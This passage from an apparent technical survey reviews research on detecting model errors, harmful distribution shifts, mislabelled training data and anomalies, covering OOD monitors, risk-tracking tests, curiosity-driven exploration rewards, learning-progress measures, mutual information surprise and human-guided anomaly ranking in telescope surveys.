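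Other researchers had already built monitors to catch errors, and in 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel had tested the top probability for detecting both errors and OOD inputs. Guérin and colleagues added a measurement of how well OOD detection works as a stand-in for error detection. They paired each of three normal collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine foreign ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of normal images, and three contained images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. They tested each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

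They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. When the foreign images came from new classes, every prediction it flagged was wrong, because the network had no correct answer available. But it caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because it accepted all the network's mistakes on normal images. On altered images, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

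These shares depend on how many images from new classes the experimenter mixes in. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes, and the network gets 93.7% of the others right, it makes about 624 mistakes on familiar classes. A perfect OOD detector would catch only the 100 errors on new classes, or 14% of all errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on the task. A monitor called Outside-the-Box accepts an input only if its feature vector falls inside boxes drawn around the training vectors. It caught the largest share of errors, but not the largest share of foreign images. When Guérin and colleagues drew the boxes without the training images that the network misclassified, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%. About 68% of flagged answers were wrong with or without those images.

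### Different scores for different errors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked their 22 scores with measures based on risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. One measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is the average risk as inputs are accepted one at a time, from most to least trusted. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted. If the first five answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the risk after each one is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which averages 0.20. A score that put both wrong answers last would lower the average to 0.13. A second measure divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of inputs, so a single early mistake counts less.

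On normal test images, where the only errors are on images close to the training data, scores based on class probabilities, including the top probability, did best for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Different scores were often best for foreign images, so an operator who wants to catch both kinds of failure may need two scores. Results in medical imaging are mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one comparison in which no score beat the top probability across all sources of failure, and another in which scores computed from feature vectors did best.

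The comparison leaves out inputs that are far from the training data but that the network still gets right. It sets foreign images against normal images that the network classified correctly, and counts every foreign image as a failure. Accepting an unfamiliar input that the network can handle therefore does not improve a score's result.

### A distant query with a known answer

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, constructed an example in which the training data settle the answers to many distant queries and leave some nearer ones open. The function to learn is

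$$f(x,y) = \sin(x^2 + y^2),$$

which describes circular ripples around the origin. The training data are 1,200 points from a quarter of a ring, at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. The queries come from the same quarter of the plane, at distances between 2.2 and 4.

The function depends only on $u = x^2 + y^2$, which runs from 1 to 4.84 in the training data and from 4.84 to 16 in the queries. The sine repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28, so subtracting 6.28 from $u$ leaves the answer unchanged. A query at distance 3 from the origin has $u = 9$, and $9 - 6.28 = 2.72$ lies inside the training range, so its answer is the same as at distance 1.65, where there are training data. A query at distance 2.5 has $u = 6.25$, which falls in the gap between the training range and its first repetition. The training data don't determine its answer, even though it is closer to them than the query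 at distance 3.

The first repetition of the training range runs from 7.28 to 11.12. The second starts at 13.57 and would end at 17.41, but the queries stop at 16. Together they cover 6.27 of the 11.16 units of $u$ (56.2%), and 56.3% of the sampled queries fell inside them.

On average, these settled queries lay 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the open ones. Rocha and colleagues also trained six networks on the data and measured the disagreement among their predictions, which developers often use as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement was 0.78 on settled queries and 0.57 on open ones. Both measures therefore tended to be higher for settled queries than for open ones, which is the wrong order, with an AUROC in that direction of 0.69 for distance and 0.67 for disagreement.

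Distance still correctly indicated that the networks' own answers were unreliable. Their error was 4.43 on settled queries and 4.21 on open ones, which is very large for a function that stays between −1 and 1. But distance ranked the queries backwards on whether the training data, combined with the right rule, determine the answer. A formula-search program recovered the sine function from the same data and answered the settled queries with an error of about $10^{-16}$, even though those queries were as far from its training data as from the networks'.

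The size of the reversal depends on where the test region stops. In order of distance, the queries form four bands: open, settled, open and settled. If Rocha and colleagues had stopped at distance 3.34, after the first settled band, the ranking would have been perfectly backwards. Stopping at 3.68, after the second open band, would have given distance an AUROC of 0.5. The 0.69 therefore can't be used to estimate how distance behaves elsewhere. The example proves only that a query can be answerable when a nearer one is not.

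The settled answers also rest on the assumption that the ripples continue. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on such assumptions. Between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, a certain polynomial differs from $\sin x$ by less than 1.1%, but farther out the two diverge widely. With enough noise, no test on data from that window can reliably distinguish the two curves. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on the sine curve, giving one the raw value $x$ and the other $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. Both had errors of about 0.3% inside the window. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the first had an error of 155.9% and the second 0.3%. If the polynomial had been the true curve, the second network's error there would have been 99.8%.

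The same thing happens with real data. When Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of planets outside the solar system, a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the data followed Kepler's law everywhere. A network trained on the raw numbers departed from the law for orbits wider than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Kepler's law is a straight line in logarithms, so whoever chose to use them had already given the fit the correct form.

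Even for one model, how an input differs from the training data can matter more than how much it differs. Rocha and colleagues trained networks to predict $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin, and built them to ignore the angle. The error was 0.046 at angles absent from the training data, about the same as on familiar points, but 4.88 at unfamiliar values of $r$.

### Using labels to find harmful shifts

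An operator who monitors a whole stream can ask directly whether the model has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that does this with true labels, which may arrive after the predictions. The test compares the model's risk, such as its error rate, before and after deployment. Let $U_S$ be an upper confidence bound on the original risk, $L_T^{(t)}$ a lower confidence bound on the new risk after $t$ labelled inputs, and $\varepsilon$ the largest increase that the operator will tolerate. The test raises an alarm when

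$$L_T^{(t)} > U_S + \varepsilon.$$

If the upper confidence bound on the original error rate is 12% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds only when the lower confidence bound on the new rate exceeds 17%. That lower bound is designed to hold across all checks together, so the operator can check after each input without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

Labels show whether a shift raises or lowers a classifier's error rate. One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations has two overlapping classes, and the rarer one makes up 25% of the original data. The best classifier for that mixture is wrong 12.7% of the time. If the rarer class shrinks to 10% of the data, the same classifier's error rate falls to 8.7%, but if that class grows to 75%, the error rate rises to 26%. A test for any change in the mixture could flag both shifts, but a test for increased risk would not flag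 the first.

How different the altered images looked to a person was a poor predictor of harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 points. The only change that consistently set off the alarm was moving the digits within the frame, which is arguably the mildest change to a person's eye. They also added three levels of fog to photographs given to a CIFAR-10 network that outputs a set of possible labels. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often.

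Labels help only if the test uses them to measure harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also gave true labels to a conformal test martingale, a test that accumulates evidence that a stream no longer comes from one fixed distribution. It responded similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. When the data were harmful from the first input, it didn't react, because the stream never changed and the test didn't compare errors with the model's original error rate.

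Later work reduces the delay before detection and the number of true labels needed. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a test of this kind detects a shift sooner when the shift raises the loss more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels predicted by another model. Suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 8% on a large unlabelled sample. On a small labelled sample, they imply 9%, while the true labels give 12%. The predicted labels understate the error rate there by 3 points, so adding 3 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11%. The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, though bad predictions make it noisier. The method requires some true labels in every round.

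Older labels can sometimes substitute for new ones. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce an observed shift on data whose labels they already have and measure how it affects the model's performance. They need to know whether the population changed or the data-preparation software broke, because either can cause the same change in the inputs. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved their performance estimates.

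### Using disagreement instead of labels

Without labels, a test has to rely on an assumption to tell whether a shift is harmful. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, assume that a model is at risk wherever an equally good model could give a different answer. Their test, the Detectron, trains new classifiers to find such models, using the same method as for the deployed one. Each new classifier must fit the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on as many new, unlabelled inputs as possible.

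Fitting the training data takes priority over disagreeing. With 10 new inputs, each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as one correct training example, so even ten disagreements can't outweigh a single extra mistake. If the new classifiers still disagree, the training data must leave those answers undetermined. The Detectron repeats the process on fresh normal inputs and raises an alarm if disagreement is unusually easy on the new inputs.

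Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first is CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs made in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10. The other two are tissue slides and heart-disease records from hospitals outside the training data. The table gives the power at a 5% false-positive rate, with relative Mahalanobis distance for comparison.

| Shift | Sample size | Detectron | Relative Mahalanobis |
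|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Heart-disease records | 10 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Heart-disease records | 50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the distance score did no better than random flagging, even though the shift was harmful. With 50 examples, it detected the two hospital shifts fairly well.

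Because all three shifts were harmful, the table doesn't show how often the Detectron would flag a harmless one. When two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but it need not be the deployed one. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore prove only that enough disagreement shows that the inputs have shifted, not that the model has become worse. The method also assumes a pure covariate shift. If the labelling rule changes while the inputs stay the same, no test on unlabelled inputs can detect the change.

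Models can also agree on a wrong answer. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the Detectron may miss harmful shifts when the family of models is poorly suited to the task. The ordinary networks that Rocha and colleagues trained on $1/r^2$ show how this could happen. At unfamiliar distances their error was 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% as large, because they all continued the curve in nearly the same straight line. Rocha and colleagues did not train these networks to disagree, so the result does not test the Detectron itself.

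Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a test called D3M that takes less computation. It samples many alternative versions of the network's last layer, so it needs neither retraining nor the original data once the model is in use. They prove that D3M will catch harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. Its power was often close to the Detectron's, but D3M was allowed a false-positive rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. D3M's power also varied widely between runs. On samples of 50 heart-disease records, it averaged 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

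### Where distance does go with error

A classifier is always wrong on inputs from classes it wasn't trained on, and unfamiliarity can also be strongly linked to error when the correct label stays the same. As Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. With equal numbers of photographs at the four brightness levels, the brightness factor alone would have an AUROC of 0.77 for separating wrong answers from right ones. An operator with no better signal would benefit from using it, but rejecting all the brightest photographs would also reject the 37.9% that the network classified correctly.

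In hospital records, distance from the training data predicted error for one kind of shift but not for another. Nguyen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, performance fell as the share of these patients rose, and every monitor they tested flagged the large shifts. When they trained on records from before 2018 and tested on later ones, performance barely changed. The monitor D3M raised few alarms on the later records, while monitors that looked for any change in the data raised more.

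## Experiments with surprise and its change during learning

The hospital monitors tested models that had finished training. While a model is still learning, its error on a given kind of data changes, and the change can show whether the data contains a pattern to learn. Researchers have used these changes to guide exploring agents, find wrong labels in training data and monitor automated experiments.

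### Three measures of surprise

"Surprise" can mean several things. Surprisal depends only on how improbable an observation was. Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moves the observer's beliefs. If $\pi(\theta)$ describes the belief about an unknown quantity $\theta$ before an observation $y$, and $\pi(\theta \mid y)$ the belief afterwards, it is

$$S_{\text{Bayes}}(y) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\theta \mid y)\,\Vert\,\pi(\theta)\big).$$

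Signed prediction error is the payoff received minus the payoff expected, $\delta = r - \hat r$, so it is positive when the payoff is higher than expected.

Suppose a slot machine pays one coin or nothing, and $\theta$ is the unknown chance that it pays. A newcomer considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely. A regular started with the same belief and has since seen 99 wins and 99 losses. Both now expect to win half the time.

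| Player and outcome | Surprisal (nats) | Bayesian surprise (nats) | Signed prediction error (coins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer wins | 0.69 | 0.19 | +0.5 |
| Newcomer loses | 0.69 | 0.19 | −0.5 |
| Regular wins | 0.69 | 0.0025 | +0.5 |
| Regular loses | 0.69 | 0.0025 | −0.5 |

Surprisal is the same in all four rows. Bayesian surprise shows that the newcomer learns more from one game than the regular does, but not who won. Only the signed error separates wins from losses, because somebody chose coins as the measure of success. It doesn't show whether a win was real, since the error would still be +0.5 if a faulty counter registered a coin that never dropped.

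The regular's tiny Bayesian surprise also shows that an experienced observer may hardly react to an important exception. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, give the example of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. One such observation would barely shift a belief built on many ordinary particles. Confidence-corrected surprise avoids this by comparing the observer's current belief with what a beginner would believe after seeing only the new observation. For the regular, it is 1.9 nats after either a win or a loss, so it makes the observer more sensitive without adding any direction.

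Neuroscientists have looked for these quantities in the brain. In *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues (2023) define novelty as unfamiliarity, regardless of what came just before, and surprise as unexpectedness given what came just before. If a screen alternates between red squares and red circles, a red circle that appears when a square was due is surprising but not novel. If the screen then switches to alternating blue squares and blue triangles, the second blue triangle is still fairly novel but no longer surprising.

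Among the experiments that Modirshanechi and colleagues review, Homann and colleagues found neurons in the visual cortex of mice that responded strongly to new images but not to familiar images that broke a pattern. Gijsen and colleagues found separate electrical signals in people for surprisal, Bayesian surprise and confidence-corrected surprise, so the brain seems to track several measures separately. This evidence comes mainly from people, since no animal study in the review compared more than one definition of surprise trial by trial. Modirshanechi and colleagues also count the unsigned reward error, $|r - \hat r|$, as a kind of surprise, and it is 0.5 in every row of the slot-machine example.

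### The noisy television

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When a task rarely gives rewards, developers often add a reward for exploring. A common choice is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next, since that error tends to be high in places it has seldom visited.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward by itself in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never saw the game score, but with one way of representing the screen, they scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that this works because game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go.

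The reward fails when something stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it. For random events, even a perfect model has an expected surprisal equal to the entropy of the outcome. A regular player of the slot machine would keep receiving an average reward of 0.69 nats per game. A television showing random static would give a much larger reward, so an agent that maximizes prediction error should stay and watch it.

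Burda and colleagues ran this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it, while agents that also received a prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

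In a second paper that year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, listed four causes of prediction error:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information or is too simple.
- The training procedure has failed to find a good solution.

Only the first makes the error a useful guide for exploration. To remove the second and third, they changed what the agent has to predict. A fixed network with random weights, $f$, turns each screen into a vector, and a second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce that vector. The reward is the second network's squared error, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$. The right answer is never random, and a network of the same design can in principle learn it, so the remaining error mostly reflects how unfamiliar the screen is.

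With this reward added to the game score, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a game at which most earlier agents had failed. But the reward is again a novelty score. In one recorded game, the reward spiked when the agent picked up an object, when it narrowly escaped an enemy and when it lost a life.

### Rewarding a falling error

Schmidhuber had proposed another remedy in 1991, rewarding the fall in error instead of the error itself. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this was the first proposed solution to the noisy-television problem.

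Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, restates the idea in terms of data compression. An agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves, so if a set of observations took 1,000 bits yesterday and takes 900 today, the reward is 100. The agent gets no reward for observing a dark room, whose description is already as short as it can be, or white noise, whose description will never get shorter. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large saving, such as using the law of gravity to shorten records of falling apples.

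A practical version measures prediction error on the same observation before and after a training step. If $e(\theta_t)$ is the error of the model at step $t$, the learning progress is

$$r_t = e(\theta_t) - e(\theta_{t+1}).$$

The change in an agent's error takes many rounds to distinguish learnable material from noise. Suppose an agent practises on both, and its average error on each starts at 1. The average falls by 0.01 per round on the learnable material and stays at 1 on the noise. Individual errors scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2.

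In the first round, the two are indistinguishable. After two rounds, the agent's error on the learnable material has fallen by only 0.01 on average, and there is a 51% chance that it has fallen more than the error on the other material. After 20 rounds, the agent can compare its average error over the first ten rounds with its average over the last ten. The expected drop on the learnable material is now 0.10, and the learnable material shows the larger drop 79% of the time. After 40 rounds, comparing the first 20 with the last 20 correctly identifies the learnable material 99% of the time.

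By then, a reward for raw error would favour the noise, because the error is still 1 there and only about 0.6 on the learnable material. But the two could not be told apart in the first round. Error on learnable material can also stay flat for a long time before it falls, for instance because the learner lacks a prerequisite, and until then the material looks like noise.

### Recent tests of learning progress

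*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares exploration rewards in a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in one half of the grid and random on every visit in the other. The agent starts at the boundary and moves one cell at a time while a model learns to predict the patterns. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's error on the half with fixed patterns.

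| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Error above a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

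A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error ended up with a model that had learned nothing useful about these cells. Random network distillation also failed on the patterns, because every random pattern is new.

One-step learning progress did much better than raw error but worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise in a measure based on one sample, the same difficulty as in the two-round comparison above. Their own method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain on each cell after learning. The reward is the current error minus this estimate:

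$$r_t = e(\theta_t) - \phi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\phi$ is the critic's estimate for the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. On a cell with random patterns, the estimate soon approaches 7.07 and the reward falls to about zero. The critic came within 5% of that value after only 400 steps, since learning how hard a cell is to predict is easier than learning its pattern. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random moves.

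The grid is small and has no walls, which makes random moves an unusually strong baseline. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a related method in more complicated environments. They trained an error model to predict the error the previous version of the main model would have made on an observation. The reward is that expected error minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. Using an expected error avoids some of the noise in comparing two individual errors.

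Their agents explored a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. They visited 1,434 on average when one wall showed flickering pixels, and 1,340 when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph. In both cases, they visited more places than agents using any other method tested. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from places visited earlier in the same episode did best, with 1,276.

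Rewarding progress can also reduce exploration when there is no noise to avoid. In a simulation of a car on a hill, an agent rewarded for progress covered 76.5% of the possible states, while one rewarded for disagreement among several models covered 91.2%. When Hou and colleagues added an action that produced random observations, coverage fell to 67.0% with the progress reward and 61.0% with the disagreement reward. The progress method's lead in the noisy version is uncertain because there were only five runs and its standard deviation was 14.6 points.

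Hou and colleagues also connect their reward to information gain, which is the same quantity as Bayesian surprise. Under their assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information, and otherwise it is at least a fixed multiple of the gain. This is only a lower bound on the reward, so a larger reward doesn't guarantee a larger gain.

### Wrong labels and hard examples

A fixed training set raises a similar problem. When a photograph labelled "dog" has a high loss, it may show a rare breed, which the network should learn, or a bird that somebody mislabelled. The two cases differ in how the loss changes during training, although the network can eventually memorize both photographs and reach a low loss on each.

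Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, track the margin, which is the logit for the assigned label minus the largest other logit. If $z^{(t)}_k(x)$ is the logit for class $k$ after pass $t$ through the data, and $y$ is the assigned label, the average margin over $T$ passes is

$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z^{(t)}_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} z^{(t)}_k(x)\Big].$$

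Suppose the rare dog has margins of −1, 0, 2 and 3 over four passes, and the mislabelled bird has −5, −4, −1 and 2. The network ends up labelling both as dogs, but their average margins are 1 and −2. Other photographs of dogs help the network recognize the rare breed. Correctly labelled birds push the network away from the wrong label, so it learns that label later and only by memorizing the photograph.

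The cutoff between hard and mislabelled examples varies with the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled photographs had negative average margins. Pleiss and colleagues find the cutoff by mislabelling some photographs on purpose. With 45,000 photographs in ten classes, they would move about 4,090 random ones to an eleventh class that doesn't exist. Every label in that class is wrong, so its members show how mislabelled examples behave. They count any other photograph as mislabelled if its average margin is at or below the 99th percentile of this group. They stop training before the network has memorized much, then repeat the procedure with a different fake group to check the photographs used in the first.

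To test the method, they gave random labels to part of the data, removed the photographs it identified and trained a new network on the rest. The table gives the error on correctly labelled test photographs.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Trained on everything | After removing suspects | Trained only on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 25.0% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 43.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% |
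| CIFAR-10, 80% | 83.4% | 45.6% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 62.5% | 38.7% | 39.0% |

The method also helped on data with no added errors. Removing 13% of CIFAR-100 lowered the test error by 1.2 percentage points. The method also picks out ambiguous photographs, so the 13% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

Other researchers use the same kind of evidence. *infoVerse* (2023) combines many measures of training examples, including how quickly a network's confidence in them rises, which is slower for mislabelled ones. In *Metadata Archaeology* (2022), Siddiqui and colleagues compare an example's loss curve with those of small groups whose type they know, such as examples they mislabelled on purpose. This method can distinguish more than two types, but somebody has to assemble the groups.

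Reducible loss turns the idea into a rule for choosing what to train on next. Mindermann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*. They first train a separate model on held-out data and use its loss on an example as an estimate of the loss that will remain after learning. Subtracting it from the current model's loss gives the reducible part:

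$$L_{\text{red}}(x,y) = L_{\text{current}}(x,y) - L_{\text{held-out}}(x,y).$$

Suppose the rare dog and the mislabelled bird both have a current loss of 2.0. If the held-out model has a loss of 0.3 on the dog and 1.9 on the bird, the reducible losses are 1.7 and 0.1, so the next training step should use the dog. An ordinary dog that the network already recognizes might have a loss of 0.1 under both models, so its reducible loss would be zero. Bhaskara and Wang's critic serves the same purpose as the held-out model, but it learns its estimates during exploration.

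### Mutual information surprise

An automated laboratory or a network of sensors chooses inputs $x$ and records outputs $y$. Wang and colleagues propose monitoring how well the inputs predict the outputs, using the mutual information

$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how uncertain they are, and $H(y \mid x)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate of $I$ after $m$ new observations are added to $n$ old ones:

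$$\mathrm{MIS} = \hat I_{n+m} - \hat I_n.$$

The estimate will move a little even if the system hasn't changed, so Wang and colleagues derive limits for normal movement. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the change should stay within

$$\log\frac{n+m}{n} \;\pm\; \sqrt{2m\log\frac{2}{\rho}}\;\frac{\log(n+m)}{n+m}.$$

For 100 old observations, 20 new ones and $\rho = 0.1$, the limits are −0.25 and +0.62 nats. Unlike surprisal, this measure has a sign. A change below the lower limit suggests that learning has stalled or that the outputs have become noisier, while a change above the upper limit suggests that the inputs have become more informative.

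An earlier version, *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), defined a normal system as one in which the distributions of inputs and outputs never change. The 2026 version requires only that the true mutual information stay constant, so an operator can start sampling a new region without the change in inputs itself counting as a surprise.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on the rule $y = x \bmod 10$, which gives the last digit of a whole number. They began with 100 observations of inputs between 0 and 30, then added new observations in six ways.

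| New observations | Result |
|---|---|
| Random inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Within the limits |
| The same observation, (7, 7), 100 times | Below the lower limit |
| New inputs with random outputs | Below the lower limit |
| Inputs from 30 to 500, each far from all earlier ones | Above the upper limit |
| Outputs that follow the rule, after random ones at the start | Above the upper limit |
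| Inputs above 30 whose outputs are shifted by 10 | Above the upper limit |

Surprisal and a form of Bayesian surprise fluctuated or drifted without giving a clear signal in most of these cases. However, the simulations don't meet all the conditions of the theorem. The theorem assumes far more possible outputs than observations, but the first five cases had ten possible outputs, so Wang and colleagues adjusted the formula for the small number. It also assumes far fewer new observations than old ones, but one case doubled the number of observations. The results therefore support the measure as a practical signal more than they confirm its false-alarm rate.

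The three results above the upper limit have different causes, and Wang and colleagues choose a response based on which entropy changed most. If the variety of inputs changed most, the system adjusts how much it explores. If the uncertainty of outputs given inputs changed most, it splits the old and new observations into two branches, continues both, and drops whichever first triggers another surprise of that kind. If the main change was that outputs became more varied, the system treats this as a discovery and carries on.

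This policy lowered the average error of four existing sampling methods by 24% to 76% on a simulated pollution map with ten mobile sensors and a new source of pollution every 50 time steps. For the method that improved most, the error fell from 6.64 to 1.60. Without the policy, increasing the number of sensors from ten to 25 lowered that method's error only to 6.23.

### Progress on a consistent falsehood

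All these methods can separate a pattern from noise, but a false pattern can be as easy to learn as a true one. If somebody swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout a training set, each network training on the correct labels has a counterpart training on the swapped labels, identical except that its "cat" and "dog" outputs are exchanged. The two networks have exactly the same loss at every step. Random starting weights are equally likely to produce either one, so the loss curves don't reveal the swap.

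The average margins are also the same, and so is the reducible loss if the held-out data contain the same swap. Mutual information doesn't change either, because it depends on how well the inputs predict the outputs, not on what the outputs are called.

Pleiss and colleagues could find wrong labels because they conflicted with one another. Even when 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the correct label was still the most common one in each class. At least 20% of the cats were labelled "cat", while each wrong label applied to fewer than 10%. If most of the cats had been labelled "dog", the correctly labelled cats would have been the exceptions. They would probably have had the lowest margins, and the method would have removed them.

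The last case in Wang and colleagues' simulations has the same ambiguity. With equal numbers of observations from the old and new regions, the mutual information rises from 2.30 to 3.00 nats, because there are now 20 possible outputs, each still determined by the input. They count this as the discovery of new behaviour. But a sensor that developed a constant error of 10 units for inputs above 30 would produce the same data, and the system would treat the fault as a discovery.

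Their policy waits for at least two new observations before it reacts. This helps against random errors but not against the faulty sensor, which would give the same wrong reading each time. As with the thermometer that read 41 °C, someone would need a second instrument to find the fault.

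## Anomalies in telescope surveys, network security and laboratory science

A second instrument can check one suspicious reading, but a telescope survey may contain thousands of odd-looking objects, so somebody has to decide which to examine further. Some belong to a kind nobody has seen before. Others are artefacts, which are marks made by the camera or the image-processing software. *SNAD* (2026) reviews one team's searches. It distinguishes outliers, which a machine picks out, from astrophysical anomalies, whose recognition depends on the expert and the task, and reports that outliers in real data are often artefacts.

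### How Astronomaly uses a person's ratings

Astronomaly (Lochner and Bassett, 2020) is a program that combines a novelty score with a person's opinion. It reduces each image to a set of features, then gives each object an anomaly score $S$. The usual method is an isolation forest, which cuts up the feature space at random until every object is separated from the rest. An object far from the others needs few cuts, so it gets a high score.

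A person then looks at the highest-scoring objects and rates each from 0 to 5 for interest. A second model learns from these ratings and predicts a rating $U$ for every other object. Astronomaly combines the two numbers into a new score:

$$\hat S = S \tanh\!\big(\delta - 1 + \operatorname{artanh} \tilde U\big), \qquad \tilde U = 0.1 + 0.85\,\frac{U}{5}, \qquad \delta = e^{d/d_0}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the object to the nearest rated one, and $d_0$ is the average of such distances.

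For an object that the person has rated, $d$ is zero and the formula becomes $S$ times $\tilde U$. An artefact with an anomaly score of 0.9 and a rating of 0 drops to 0.09. A pair of merging galaxies with a score of 0.6 and a rating of 5 drops only to 0.57, so it now ranks above the artefact. Ratings have less effect on objects farther from those the person has rated. An unrated object with a predicted rating of 0 keeps 37% of its score at a quarter of the average distance from a rated object, and 95% at the average distance. Objects in unexplored regions therefore keep roughly their original rank, which gives the person a chance to see them.

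The multiplier never exceeds 1, so a rating can lower an object's anomaly score but not raise it. An object that starts with a low score can rise in the ranking only when others fall.

In a simulation, Lochner and Bassett mixed about 49,500 ordinary curves with three kinds of odd ones, 150 of each. They labelled one kind very interesting, one somewhat interesting and one boring, a choice they called arbitrary. The very interesting kind scored low at first because it resembled the ordinary curves. By 100 ratings, it dominated the top of the list.

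### One interesting object in two thousand

In *Astronomaly at scale* (2024), Etsebeth, Lochner and colleagues ran the Astronomaly program on 3,884,404 galaxy images. When they ranked the images by anomaly score alone, the top 2,000 included only one interesting object and 1,763 artefacts or sources that the survey's software had masked.

The lead author then rated 10,000 images in rounds of 2,000, which took several hours. The search found 1,635 anomalies: 1,609 candidate mergers, 18 objects that nobody could identify at a glance, and eight candidate gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends light from objects behind them. Etsebeth and colleagues say all 1,635 were in the final top 2,000. But that ranking includes images the lead author had already rated, so a user would have to look at more than 2,000 images to get the same result. About 16% of the 10,000 rated images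 were interesting, compared with 0.05% in the first list. Almost half of the 10,000 were artefacts, masked sources or images too faint to use.

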